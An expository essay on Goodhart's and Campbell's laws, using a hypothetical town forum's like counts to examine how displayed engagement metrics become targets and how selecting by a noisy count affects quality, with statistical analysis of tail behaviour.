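# Goodhart's law and displayed metrics: what happens when engagement counts become the target

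## Measures, displayed counts and targets

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number people use as evidence of something tends to become worse evidence once they work to raise it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about the money supply. Others have since applied it to exam results, crime figures and university audits. It applies just as well to the counts of likes, shares and views that websites display beside users' posts.

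For example, a discussion site for one town might have a few thousand members who post short claims and forecasts about why the river flooded, whether the new bus timetable has cut waiting times, or whether the bridge will reopen by March. The site's operators want the posts to be accurate. Each post has a like button and a displayed count of the members who have pressed it.

The site's *goal* is what its operators want more of, which here is accurate posts. A post is *accurate* if its claim is true or turns out to be true. If the bridge opens in February, a forecast of "by March" was accurate, however few people liked it. But nobody can tell whether a post is accurate just by reading it on the day it goes up, so the operators need a stand-in. A *measure* is a number that somebody uses as evidence of how close they are to the goal, and the like count can serve as one. It is also a *displayed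 count*, which is a measure that the site shows publicly beside the thing it measures. *Engagement* covers all the reactions a site records (clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time).

A measure becomes a *target* when someone tries to raise it or uses it to select things. An author who rewrites her opening line to get more likes has made the like count a target. Operators who put the most-liked post in a weekly newsletter have also made it a target, even if no author knows about the newsletter.

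Suppose nobody on the site does either of these things yet. The like count may then be decent evidence that a post is right. Say the operators go back over 200 old posts whose claims they can now check, and find that 70 of the 100 most-liked posts were right, compared with 50 of the other 100. These figures are invented but plausible, because members who knew something about bridges would have liked the posts that fitted what they knew. A reader in a hurry would benefit from checking the count.

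### Three statements of the law

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he made his remark. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were adopting monetary targets in those years. Each targeted the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would explain some of that, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets. So at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed as a law that "any observed statistical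 regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on a limited set of observations and no theory.

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell approached the problem through the evaluation of government programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposes two "pessimistic laws", which people usually quote as one. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more reason people have to falsify the indicator, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt" whatever it was supposed to track. His example of police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, shows both effects. Citing Jerome Skolnick's research on policing, he describes police forces that were under pressure to raise the rate and made it inaccurate by not recording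 complaints, or not recording them until they had solved the crime. They also corrupted the justice process through deals in which a burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had published much the same idea a year earlier. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart the more everyone expects them to get one.

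Whether Goodhart or Campbell was first is mildly disputed. Goodhart's name is better known, but Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's Sydney paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says Campbell arguably has precedence, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. The dates seem to support this, although the 1976 text doesn't establish whether the Visegrád version already contained the famous sentence.

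The difference between these claims matters more, because a site can have one problem without the other. Suppose some authors in the town start buying likes from fake accounts, and the bought likes land on good and bad posts alike. The operators check another 200 posts and find that 60 of the 100 most liked are accurate, as are 60 of the other 100. The statistical regularity has collapsed, as in Goodhart's remark, and the count is no longer a good measure, as in Strathern's. But the posts are no worse, since 120 out of 200 were accurate in both checks.

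Suppose instead that nobody buys likes, but authors begin to hurry because the earliest post on any subject gets the most likes. Now 50 of the 100 most-liked posts are right, and 30 of the other 100. The gap is still twenty points, so the count separates better posts from worse ones about as well as before, but the number of accurate posts on the site has fallen from 120 to 80. This is the corruption of a social process that Campbell described, and neither Goodhart's sentence nor Strathern's covers it. The short web note *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* makes roughly this distinction, between the value of a measure and the corruption it causes. It quotes Cat Hicks, a psychologist who studies software teams, on how people in technology cite Goodhart: "I think most of the time we mean Campbell’s law".

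Goodhart's and Strathern's ideas are closer to each other, but they also differ. In Goodhart's case, a central bank wants to use a regularity to control an outcome, so it changes the money supply and expects inflation to follow. The operators of the town site would be doing the same if they noticed that well-liked posts are more often right and so added ten free likes to every post. There would be no reason to expect the posts to improve. Strathern is concerned with numbers used to grade things, which fail when people can no longer use them to distinguish good from bad.

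Goodhart's account also covers the people who set the target. He compares his law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when the rules governing them change. Goodhart thinks his law is a bit more general, because an authority that has announced a target wants to claim success and may not intervene when it sees someone manipulating the result. Similarly, platform operators who have promised advertisers rising engagement have little reason to look for fake accounts.

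### What distortion requires

Plenty of measures never go wrong in any of these ways. *Distortion*, meaning either that a measure loses its link to the goal or that treating it as a target harms the goal, needs three things:

- The measure is imperfect, so that it and the goal can come apart.
- Something depends on it, such as money, a job, standing among one's peers or a place at the top of a page.
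- It can rise in some way that does nothing for the goal.

A measure that can rise without any progress towards the goal is imperfect, but a badly inaccurate measure may still be one that nobody can influence. A noisy count can also rise by chance, so choosing posts by it can mislead the operators even when no one is trying to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish at least four such mechanisms. Deliberately raising a measure through acts that don't serve the goal, or that harm it, is usually called *gaming*. *Optimisation pressure* is the strength of the push on a measure, whether from effort or from selection.

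A weather station thermometer meets two of the conditions. It is imperfect, because it drifts and direct sun on the casing warms it, and anyone who can reach it can raise the reading with a cigarette lighter without warming the town. The readings still remain good year after year because nobody gains from a higher number.

In April 2026 a thermometer in Paris may have lost that protection. Users of Polymarket, a site for betting on real-world events, could bet on the city's top temperature, and the bets reportedly depended on a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport that belongs to the French weather service, Météo-France. According to Euronews (2026), the reading rose 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April while other sources showed different figures, and a user who had bet heavily on a warm day made almost €30,000. A second spike came on 15 April according to NPR's *French police probe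 suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), or on 19 April according to Euronews. NPR reports that one trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump, and Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police.

Nobody had proved tampering at the time of these reports, and the hair dryer in most retellings is an online rumour. If someone did warm the sensor, it had always been vulnerable to that, and betting had added a financial motive. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport, but bets still depend on the reading.

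An older comparison from Campbell suggests that what depends on a count can matter more to its reliability than how easy it is to tamper with. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, but people trusted the census and doubted the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. This is weak evidence, since it is one observer's account of one city, and Campbell himself says his evidence is mostly anecdotal.

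Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* applies the same reasoning more generally, comparing the true value of a spending figure with the value that officials report. With no incentive to misreport, the two are likely to match. Once there is a reward for showing more or less of some kind of spending, the reported figure shifts by an amount that outsiders can't observe, so figures from before and after the reward are no longer comparable. Similarly, a rise in the town site's average likes from one year to the next might reflect better posts or harder-working authors, and the count alone doesn't show which.

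Distortion is not inevitable when people have a stake in a measure. Campbell lists the cost-of-living index among the indicators that already feed into political decisions, but later calls it "relatively immune to distortion", presumably because people who want a different figure can't easily manipulate the prices that go into it. He wanted researchers to study how such indicators work and copy whatever protects them. Goodhart's "will tend to" and Campbell's "the more" both allow for such cases, but Strathern's sentence, taken literally, does not.

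A like count is an imperfect measure from the start, because members also like posts for being funny or kind, or because a friend wrote them. An author can also raise it easily without being right, by asking friends for likes, opening a second account, or telling people what they already believe. Whether the count stays useful therefore depends mostly on what it is used to decide, which is the one condition the operators can do much about.

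### One count, three jobs

On a typical site, readers use the displayed count to decide what to open and, to some extent, what to believe. Authors take it as a reward, in the form of standing in the town, payment, or the small pleasure of watching the number climb. The site's software uses it to order posts on the front page. The software's *ranking objective* is the quantity it maximises when choosing what to show, whether or not users can see that quantity. For the town site, we assume the ranking objective is the number of likes a post is likely to get.

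Different people have reason to influence the count in each case. A councillor who wants residents to believe the bridge is on schedule cares about what readers conclude from the number, and may not mind whose post carries it. An author cares about her own total. The ranking matters to anyone who wants attention, but it also applies pressure when nobody is trying to influence it, because the software keeps picking well-liked posts over the rest.

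The operators can separate these uses of the count. They could show it under every post but rank posts by date. They could show each author only the likes on her own posts. Or they could remove the count and keep the like button.

In that last arrangement, the site hides the like counts but still records every like and sorts posts by them, so a post with 90 likes appears above a post with 12. Readers no longer see the figure, although anyone who knows how the page works can guess at it from the order. Authors lose some of the reward, but an author whose post stays at the top all morning will still notice the replies coming in. The hidden count remains a target because the software ranks posts by it, and this will be true until the operators choose something else to sort by. Visitors can't tell from the page whether the operators have done so.

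## How a displayed count comes to be pursued

A site can display a count without anyone pursuing it. The town site could show likes for years while its authors wrote about the river and the buses as before. When a count becomes a target, it tends to happen in one of four ways. Someone rewards people for a high count. Authors adjust to the likes they get, perhaps without noticing. Authors come to want likes for their own sake. Or the site selects posts by their likes, which favors posts with high counts even if no author cares about likes. All four can happen at once, but only some depend on people seeing the number.

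### Rewards for a high count

*U.S. News & World Report* publishes a ranking of American law schools that applicants, donors and employers all read. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder use it as their main example of reactivity, the tendency of people to change what they do because someone is measuring them.

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen retells Espeland and Sauder's account, from their book *Engines of Anxiety*, of how rankings changed law schools. Before the rankings, some schools trained corporate lawyers, some concentrated on academic research, and some served their local community or groups the profession had neglected. The ranking formula gave no credit for serving a neglected community, so a school that stuck to that mission fell in the rankings and then quickly lost donations and applicants. Espeland and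 Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around what the formula counted, especially new students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate.

A dean could have done all this while thinking the ranking worthless. Nguyen likewise notes that the schools' behaviour may simply reflect perverse incentives, with administrators complying but keeping their own values. The evidence comes largely from what people in and around law schools told the researchers, and the schools faced other pressures in those years. Still, the schools' changes correspond fairly closely to what the formula counted.

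The town site would have the same problem if the local paper paid £20 a week to the author of the most-liked post, even if nobody believed that likes meant anything.

### Learning from likes

A like can also be a small reward in itself. A rat presses a lever more often when it gets more food for doing so. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) asked whether likes affect people's posting in the same way.

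In one model of social media posting, a user who posts more often spends more effort, while a user who waits longer misses more likes. The more likes her posts usually get, the more she misses by waiting. In a simple version, a gap of *t* days between posts means *C/t* in effort and *R × t* in missed likes, where *C* is how tiresome she finds posting and *R* is her average rate of likes. The sum is lowest when *t* = √(*C/R*), so if her rate of likes quadrupled, she would do best to halve the gap. She doesn't have to calculate this, because she shortens or lengthens her gaps depending on how the likes for each post compare with what she has come to expect.

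Lindström and colleagues fitted their model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. For about 70% of the 2,039 Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than one in which each user has a fixed habit. Gaps between posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when a user's rate of likes was high than when it was low. On forums for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where fewer people post for money, the gaps were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter, respectively.

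A holiday, for example, might lead people both to post more and to get more likes, so the researchers also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 participants could post memes as often as they wanted to what looked like an audience of other users. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce, so likes do affect how often people post, at least over 25 minutes.

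None of this concerns what people post, and an author who posted more often with the same care would do the town no harm. The better evidence on content is *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021), which defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the other half about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane.

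The researchers then compared the outrage in each user's tweets with the likes and shares her outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for how much she tweeted, how many followers she had and how her other tweets had done. A user whose outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day.

The effect is small. Someone who would have written 100 outraged tweets writes 102 or 103. Brady and colleagues suggest that it could add up over time and across a network, but they found that feedback had less influence on people who had been tweeting for longer. They think these users may have adjusted most early on, in which case the 2–3% understates the total. The weaker influence might also mean that the effect levels off. In two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 240 people in all, positive feedback for outrage made people more likely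 to express it again, which supports the causal reading.

There is some doubt about how precisely such data can identify learning. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* points out that researchers can define "rewards received" in several ways, such as the likes on the last post or the average over yesterday's posts, and that it is hard to tell which resulting pattern reflects the process they have in mind. An outraged post may also still be accurate. The Twitter study adds that likes can change the content of posts as well as their number.

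In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to likes and other feedback on their own tweets. Brady and colleagues think these users are guided more by the posts around them. If so, a user can pick up a popular style without looking at a count.

### Value capture

Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where a number changes what a person cares about. These interest him more than cases like the dean, who may despise the ranking, or the Twitter user, who may not know that her tone has changed. Value capture has three conditions: a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their setting presents them with a simple, explicit version of those values, typically a number; and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

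Nguyen's opening example is a couple who went on holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. Both wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

A person can use a number without being captured by it. She might count her steps for a few months, ask herself whether she feels any better, and stop counting if she doesn't. But Nguyen also describes *application capture*, in which a person still describes her values in the old terms but applies them according to the number. An academic says sincerely that she is after truth and understanding, but judges whether an article succeeded by its citations. The same would be true of an author on the town site who sincerely believes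 she posts to keep her neighbours informed but judges each week's posts by their likes.

As evidence, he cites law school applicants. Students who chose by rank were partly responding to incentives, since employers look at rank too. But according to Espeland and Sauder, most of them seemed to care about rank directly and took the "best" school to be the highest on the list. He also cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report on how much the ranking left out, but governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to move up, although no concrete reward depended on their rank.

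The United Nations case is the more useful of the two, because capture and incentives usually look the same from outside. A student who wants the top-ranked school for its own sake fills in the same application as one who wants a job. To tell them apart, one would have to remove the reward and see whether the student still wanted the school. The index comes fairly close to that test, though a government may still gain some prestige from a better rank.

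Nguyen's *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021) applies the idea to likes. People talk to inform, persuade, make friends or work something out together, and Twitter scores all of it in likes, retweets and followers. Nguyen remarks that a Twitter user can see exactly how she compares with anyone else, whereas people don't usually leave a party with a ranked list of the best conversationalists. Games are satisfying partly because their goals are clear, and a user who adopts the score as her goal gets some of the same pleasure. Nguyen calls the scoring an invitation to adopt that goal, which users can decline.

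Nguyen thinks that even if every user pressed the like button in good faith, the total would be a poor summary of what a community values. A like records a first impression, so the total misses posts that readers come to appreciate weeks later. It also doesn't measure how much a post meant to anyone, so one that mildly pleases fifty people beats one that changes how two people think. He compares this with the film site Rotten Tomatoes, where a film that every critic finds slightly above average scores 100%, and a film that half find brilliant and half find baffling scores 50%. If everyone pursues the same total, the community also loses the variety of motives that helps it find things out.

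Some users may treat Twitter purely as a game, writing whatever gets the most likes and forgetting about them when they log off. This isn't capture, because their lasting values haven't changed, but readers who take the posts as sincere will be just as misinformed as if the writers had been captured.

Nguyen has since published a book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* (January 2026). In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he describes how people are presented with a simplified version of their values, and then "the simplified version takes over".

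In *Lost in Translation* (2012), the management researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler describe a related idea called *surrogation*, in which managers lose sight of the strategy that a measure represents and act as though the measure were the strategy. A manager whose firm wants satisfied customers, for example, may start to treat the survey score as if it were customer satisfaction. In the paper's experiments, managers did this less when their pay depended on several measures of the strategy than when it depended on one.

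Surrogation is a mistake, whereas value capture is a change in what someone wants. If the town site's operators see likes rise and report that the posts have become more accurate, they have surrogated. They still want accuracy but have misjudged how much they are getting, so checking old posts might correct their mistake. An author whose values have been captured may already know that her most-liked posts aren't her most accurate, and she would learn nothing new from the same check. Application capture is close to surrogation, and it may often be impossible to tell which of the two has occurred.

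### The case for scores

Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the step count to motivate them. The game designer Jane McGonigal, Nguyen's main opponent on this, argues that points and levels can make dull but worthwhile activities enjoyable. By the same reasoning, like counts on the town site would encourage residents to post things they would otherwise keep to themselves. The experiment by Lindström and colleagues gives this some support, since people posted sooner when likes were plentiful.

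Nguyen agrees that scores motivate people, but argues that they also change the activity being scored. When Disney introduced leaderboards for its hospitality staff, productivity rose, but so did injuries, and the workers called the system the "electronic whip". Scoring may do little damage where the aim is simple, as it perhaps is in learning vocabulary, but conversation has too many aims for scoring to be so harmless.

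McGonigal's side could answer that a score is only a rule of thumb, and that people with limited time need such rules. Nguyen accepts this as long as the user can check the rule against what she really wants and change it. A runner who counts miles can stop when her knees hurt, but a Twitter user can't change what Twitter counts. The number also appears after every post, whether or not she has decided to go by it.

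Nguyen concedes that scores also help large numbers of people work together. Cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population takes a precise target that everyone understands, and he thinks such a target can be worth the loss of nuance. In a lightly fictionalised example from his own university, the humanities departments agreed to defend themselves against budget cuts by pressing for 5% more faculty positions and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He wanted to add creative work, but nobody could think how to track it over the years.

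He calls his answer "value federalism". People should pursue some values at a large scale and others in small groups or alone, just as a country makes some laws nationally and others locally, and they should keep the standardised targets inside the projects that need them.

That seems right for exercise or music, where people do well to want different things. It is less convincing for the town site, because whether the bridge reopens by March doesn't depend on personal fit. Residents have good reason to want the same thing from every forecast, so a shared standard would suit them. The objection to likes is that they measure something other than what residents want from a forecast.

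### Selection without intent

A count can act as a target even when nobody wants it to rise. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed this with a computer simulation of science in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). Their simulated labs test ideas, most of which are false, and publish positive results. A lab that takes more care gets fewer false positives but works more slowly. Occasionally a lab closes and is replaced by a new one, which copies the methods of a lab that has published a lot and makes small random changes to them.

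Suppose two hypothetical labs work in a field where one idea in ten is true, and both detect 80% of the true ones. The careful lab tests 200 ideas and mistakes 5% of the false ones for true, so it publishes 16 correct findings and 9 wrong ones. The hasty lab tests 300 ideas but mistakes 20% of the false ones for true, so it publishes 24 correct findings and 54 wrong ones. The hasty lab has 78 papers to the careful lab's 25, and new labs will copy its methods.

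Over many rounds of the simulation, care declined and the share of false findings rose. No lab cheated or set out to publish more. Adding replication studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

A simulation can only show that such a process would work. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed about sixty years of estimates of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the behavioural sciences. They found no improvement, despite repeated calls for it. This fits their model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that large studies cost too much.

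Suppose an author on the town site never looks at her counts. She posts about the river twenty times a year because she likes rivers. Fifteen posts are careful readings of the water gauge and five are jokes, which get more likes. The site promotes only its most-liked posts, so most residents see just her jokes, even though nobody pays her, no feedback reaches her, and she cares about the same things as before.

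The count is a target because the site selects by it, even though it would be odd to say that she is pursuing likes. The operators who set up the promotion are responsible for the pressure, even if they only meant it to fill the front page. For now, she can write as she pleases, and her twenty posts are no worse for the promotion. But newcomers will learn from the front page what a post should look like, and authors whose careful posts go unread may give up. In a few years the site could be full of jokes even if no author has changed how she writes, much as careful labs died out in the simulation.

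### Who has to see the count

Selection works even if only the software can see the number. Rewards require somebody to act on the number and the author to know, or at least suspect, that this is happening. The law schools' ranks had to be public because applicants and donors gave the rewards. But a site that paid its authors by a secret tally could also expect them to respond, once they had worked out what they were being paid for.

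An author can learn from likes only if the feedback reaches her, and a private notification is enough. Value capture also requires her to see a score. Nguyen thinks a shared public number is especially tempting because everyone understands it, so people can easily use it to justify themselves to others.

If the operators hid the counts from readers but let authors see their own, they would remove the status authors get from a publicly high count and any likes readers give because others already have. They would probably also weaken value capture. Authors could still learn from their likes, and even if every count were hidden, they could imitate the posts at the top of the page. As long as the site kept promoting posts by likes, residents would still see only jokes from the author who writes about the river.

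## What choosing by the count does to quality

Suppose the town site starts putting its ten most-liked posts of the year on the front page, and nobody changes what they write or like. The count then affects only which posts residents see.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail. In *regressional* failure, choosing posts with high counts also means choosing lucky ones. In *extremal* failure, the highest counts occur in unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between count and quality no longer holds. *Causal* failure occurs when somebody raises the count without improving quality, and *adversarial* failure when people with other aims exploit the site's reliance on the count. The first two result from selection alone, so they can affect a site even if nobody changes their behaviour.

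### Luck in the count

Most posts make several claims, so a post can be more or less accurate. Give each post a quality score, *G*, for how accurate it is, on a scale where the average post scores 0 and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 1. Put the like count on the same scale and call it *M*. The *discrepancy*, *D*, is whatever else goes into the count, such as likes for a good joke or for posting at lunchtime:

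*M* = *G* + *D*

Suppose that *D* also averages 0 and is independent of quality, and that *D* and quality both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve on which values far from the average are very rare. We can then calculate the expected quality of a post whose count is *m*.

The trick is to find the fraction *b* of the count that leaves a remainder, *G* − *bM*, unrelated to the count. The covariance of *G* with *M* is var(*G*), because *D* is independent of *G*. The covariance of *bM* with *M* is *b* × (var(*G*) + var(*D*)). The remainder is uncorrelated with the count when these two are equal, which gives *b* = var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*D*)). With normal variables like these, uncorrelated also means independent, so knowing the count tells us nothing about the remainder, and its average stays at 0. Hence:

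expected quality given *M* = *m* is *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*D*))

If luck varies as much as quality does, half of a post's lead over the average count reflects quality. A post whose count is 3 points above average is then probably about 1.5 points better than average, and the other 1.5 points are luck. If the variance of luck is only a quarter of the variance of quality, four-fifths of the lead reflects quality.

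The operators' top posts will therefore tend to be worse than their counts suggest. The operators have still chosen well, because a higher count always means higher expected quality. To correct their estimates, they can multiply each count by the fraction. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider the regressional form the easiest of the four to beat for a similar reason.

The web post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional form doesn't feel like what the original law was about, and that any definition of Goodhart's law that includes it will be very broad. The objection has some merit, because the central banks Goodhart described relied on a regularity that broke down, whereas in the regressional form the regularity holds and someone has inferred too much from it. Manheim and Garrabrant include the form because it is unavoidable, since the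 highest scores on any inexact measure will overstate the goal.

### Ten lucky posts

Suppose the range of quality stays the same, but luck affects only ten of 1,000 posts, picked at random. Those ten gain 10 points each, perhaps because a footballer who grew up in the town shared them. The other 990 have counts that match their quality exactly.

The best of 1,000 posts usually has a quality score a little above 3, so the ten shared posts fill the top ten places however good or bad they are. Because they were picked at random, the average quality of the front page is close to 0, while the ten best posts on the site average about 2.65.

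The variance of the discrepancy is 0.99 on this site, almost the same as on a site where normally distributed luck varies as much as quality. The correlation between count and quality across all 1,000 posts is therefore about 0.71 on both, so operators who calculated only that correlation couldn't tell which kind of site they had. The table shows the average expected quality of the posts they chose.

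| Posts chosen from 1,000 | Choosing by quality itself | Choosing by count, normal luck | Choosing by count, ten lucky posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Top 100 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Top 50 | 2.06 | 1.46 | 1.72 |
| Top 10 | 2.65 | 1.87 | 0.00 |

With normal luck, choosing fewer posts always raises their quality. With the ten lucky posts, it raises quality until the operators are down to about 50 posts, then lowers it. The second count is better for picking 50 or 100 posts and fails only at the very top, which is the part a front page uses.

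### When the highest counts are a different kind of post

In the second example, the discrepancy is independent of quality, as in the regressional form. But every post with a count above about 7 reached that count because of the footballer, so the usual link between count and quality is missing among the highest counts, as in the extremal form.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of the extremal form. In *model insufficiency*, the same relationship holds everywhere, but people have learned only a rough version of it from ordinary cases. For example, accuracy might rise almost linearly from 0 to 50 likes, level off at 80, and then decline. Operators who have checked only posts with fewer than 50 likes would reasonably extend the line and expect a post with 400 likes to be extremely accurate.

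In a *change of regime*, the relationship between the measure and what it is meant to measure changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The town site has only a few thousand members, so a post with 20,000 likes must have got most of them from people who have never seen the bridge. Those likes are almost no evidence about the bridge, even though members' likes may be decent evidence.

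Multiplying the count by a fraction doesn't solve either problem, because the operators would have estimated the fraction from ordinary posts. Demski and Garrabrant compare the extremal form to extrapolation and think it is harder to anticipate than the regressional form. A site that has always selected loosely by the count may have no record of what happens when it selects only the posts with the highest counts.

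### Thick tails

The footballer is an extreme case, and real luck probably falls somewhere between it and the bell curve. The important property is the *tail* of the discrepancy, or how quickly values become rarer as they get larger. On a bell curve, large values soon become almost impossible. Under a power law, which has a thick tail, doubling the size of a stroke of luck makes it rarer by roughly the same factor however large it already was, so enormous strokes of luck do occur.

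El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how different tails affect selection. They keep only the items with the highest measure and ask whether measure and goal are still correlated among them. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation falls to around zero, so that pushing the measure further is useless, and *strong* if it turns negative, so that pushing further does harm. For most of their results they assume, as above, that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

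When quality and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. An exponential tail is thicker than a bell curve's but thinner than a power law's. When the discrepancy has an exponential tail and quality has a ceiling, average quality rises for a while and then stays flat, however strict the selection becomes. With a power-law discrepancy, average quality rises and then drops back to what a random choice would give.

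As the quality of the chosen posts falls, the better ones among them tend to have lower counts. A poor post needs more luck than a good one to reach a very high count. If luck follows a power law, the amount by which it exceeds a high threshold tends to be proportional to that threshold. The poor posts that are chosen therefore tend to exceed the cutoff by more and have higher counts than the good ones.

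Quality can also have a thick tail, if a few posts are vastly better than the rest. If its tail is thicker than that of the discrepancy between count and quality, a huge count almost certainly belongs to an extremely good post, and the count becomes a better guide to quality as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy has the much thicker tail, the strong version of Goodhart's law applies, though its effect may appear only when selection is very strict. In one of the paper's examples, it appeared only at about the top one in four million.

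El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how far selection can safely go. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99, one can keep as little as the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires 0.99995. Hardly any measure in ordinary use is that good. But the rule comes from cases where the discrepancy between measure and goal is small and has a thick tail, and it can be far too strict elsewhere. Under the rule, the town site, with a correlation of 0.71, should not select at all, yet on both versions of the site in the table the top 50 posts are better than the average post by roughly a point and a half.

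The rule can also be too lenient, because the discrepancy may depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest for the worst items. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of the selected items falls without limit. On the town site, the equivalent would be false rumours that usually get about as few likes as they deserve but occasionally spread across the country.

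They also simulated choosing a recommendation algorithm for a user who becomes hooked on whatever she is shown. The measure underestimated how easily she gets hooked, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The algorithm with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539. The authors don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that choosing by a measure can lead to a very bad choice even when the measure correlates well with the goal.

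### Whether a target always stops being a good measure

Strathern's sentence, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good one, makes no exception for thin tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, supply the exception. They look at what happens to the goal itself as well as the correlation, and distinguish these outcomes:

- With *no Goodhart*, the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.
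- In the *benign* case, the correlation among the chosen items goes to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- In the *weak* case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the *strong* case, the goal falls to its minimum. This is a harsher definition than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, which asks only for a negative correlation.

Normal luck on the town site does little harm. Among the ten most-liked posts, the order is a poor guide to which is best, because all ten are good and much of the difference in their counts is luck. In that narrow sense the count has ceased to be a good measure. But the top ten are better on average than the top 50, which are better than the top 100, so operators who took Strathern's sentence as advice and stopped selecting by the count would get worse posts.

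Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this holds even when quality and discrepancy are correlated, as long as the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the discrepancy. The second condition matters on a site where jokes get more likes but are less accurate. Suppose the variance of quality is 1, the variance of the discrepancy is 4 and their covariance is −1.5. Each extra point of count then predicts a quarter of a point less quality. The count on such a site was a bad measure before anyone selected by it, so this isn't really a counterexample to the benign case.

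In the strong example, the discrepancy between count and quality has a thick tail and tends to be largest where quality is lowest, so selecting harder by the count drives quality to its minimum. Oddly, quality falls faster in this example if the tail is somewhat thinner. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing both how thick the tail is and which posts tend to have the largest discrepancies.

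Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach similar conclusions for a site that accepts every post whose count is above some threshold. If the discrepancy between count and quality is independent of quality and has a sufficiently thin tail, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality has no ceiling. If the discrepancy's tail is thick, and sufficiently thicker than quality's, expected quality returns to the average for all posts. They call this outcome catastrophic, although it is no worse for the operators than not selecting at all.

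Kwa and colleagues also give an example of how much the first result depends on luck being independent of quality. In it, the count is exactly right for very good and very bad posts, but for middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1, it includes normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 2. The luck averages zero at every level of quality and has a thin tail, but at high thresholds, middling posts with good luck still vastly outnumber excellent ones. As the threshold keeps rising, expected quality stops improving and approaches a limit. The paper gives that limit as 0, though it works out at 1, the top of the middling range.

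So the slogan is false as a universal rule. Whether it holds for a particular site depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution and on how the discrepancy varies with quality. The site's operators may not know either, and they can't learn them from a correlation calculated over all their posts.

### A measured rise and fall

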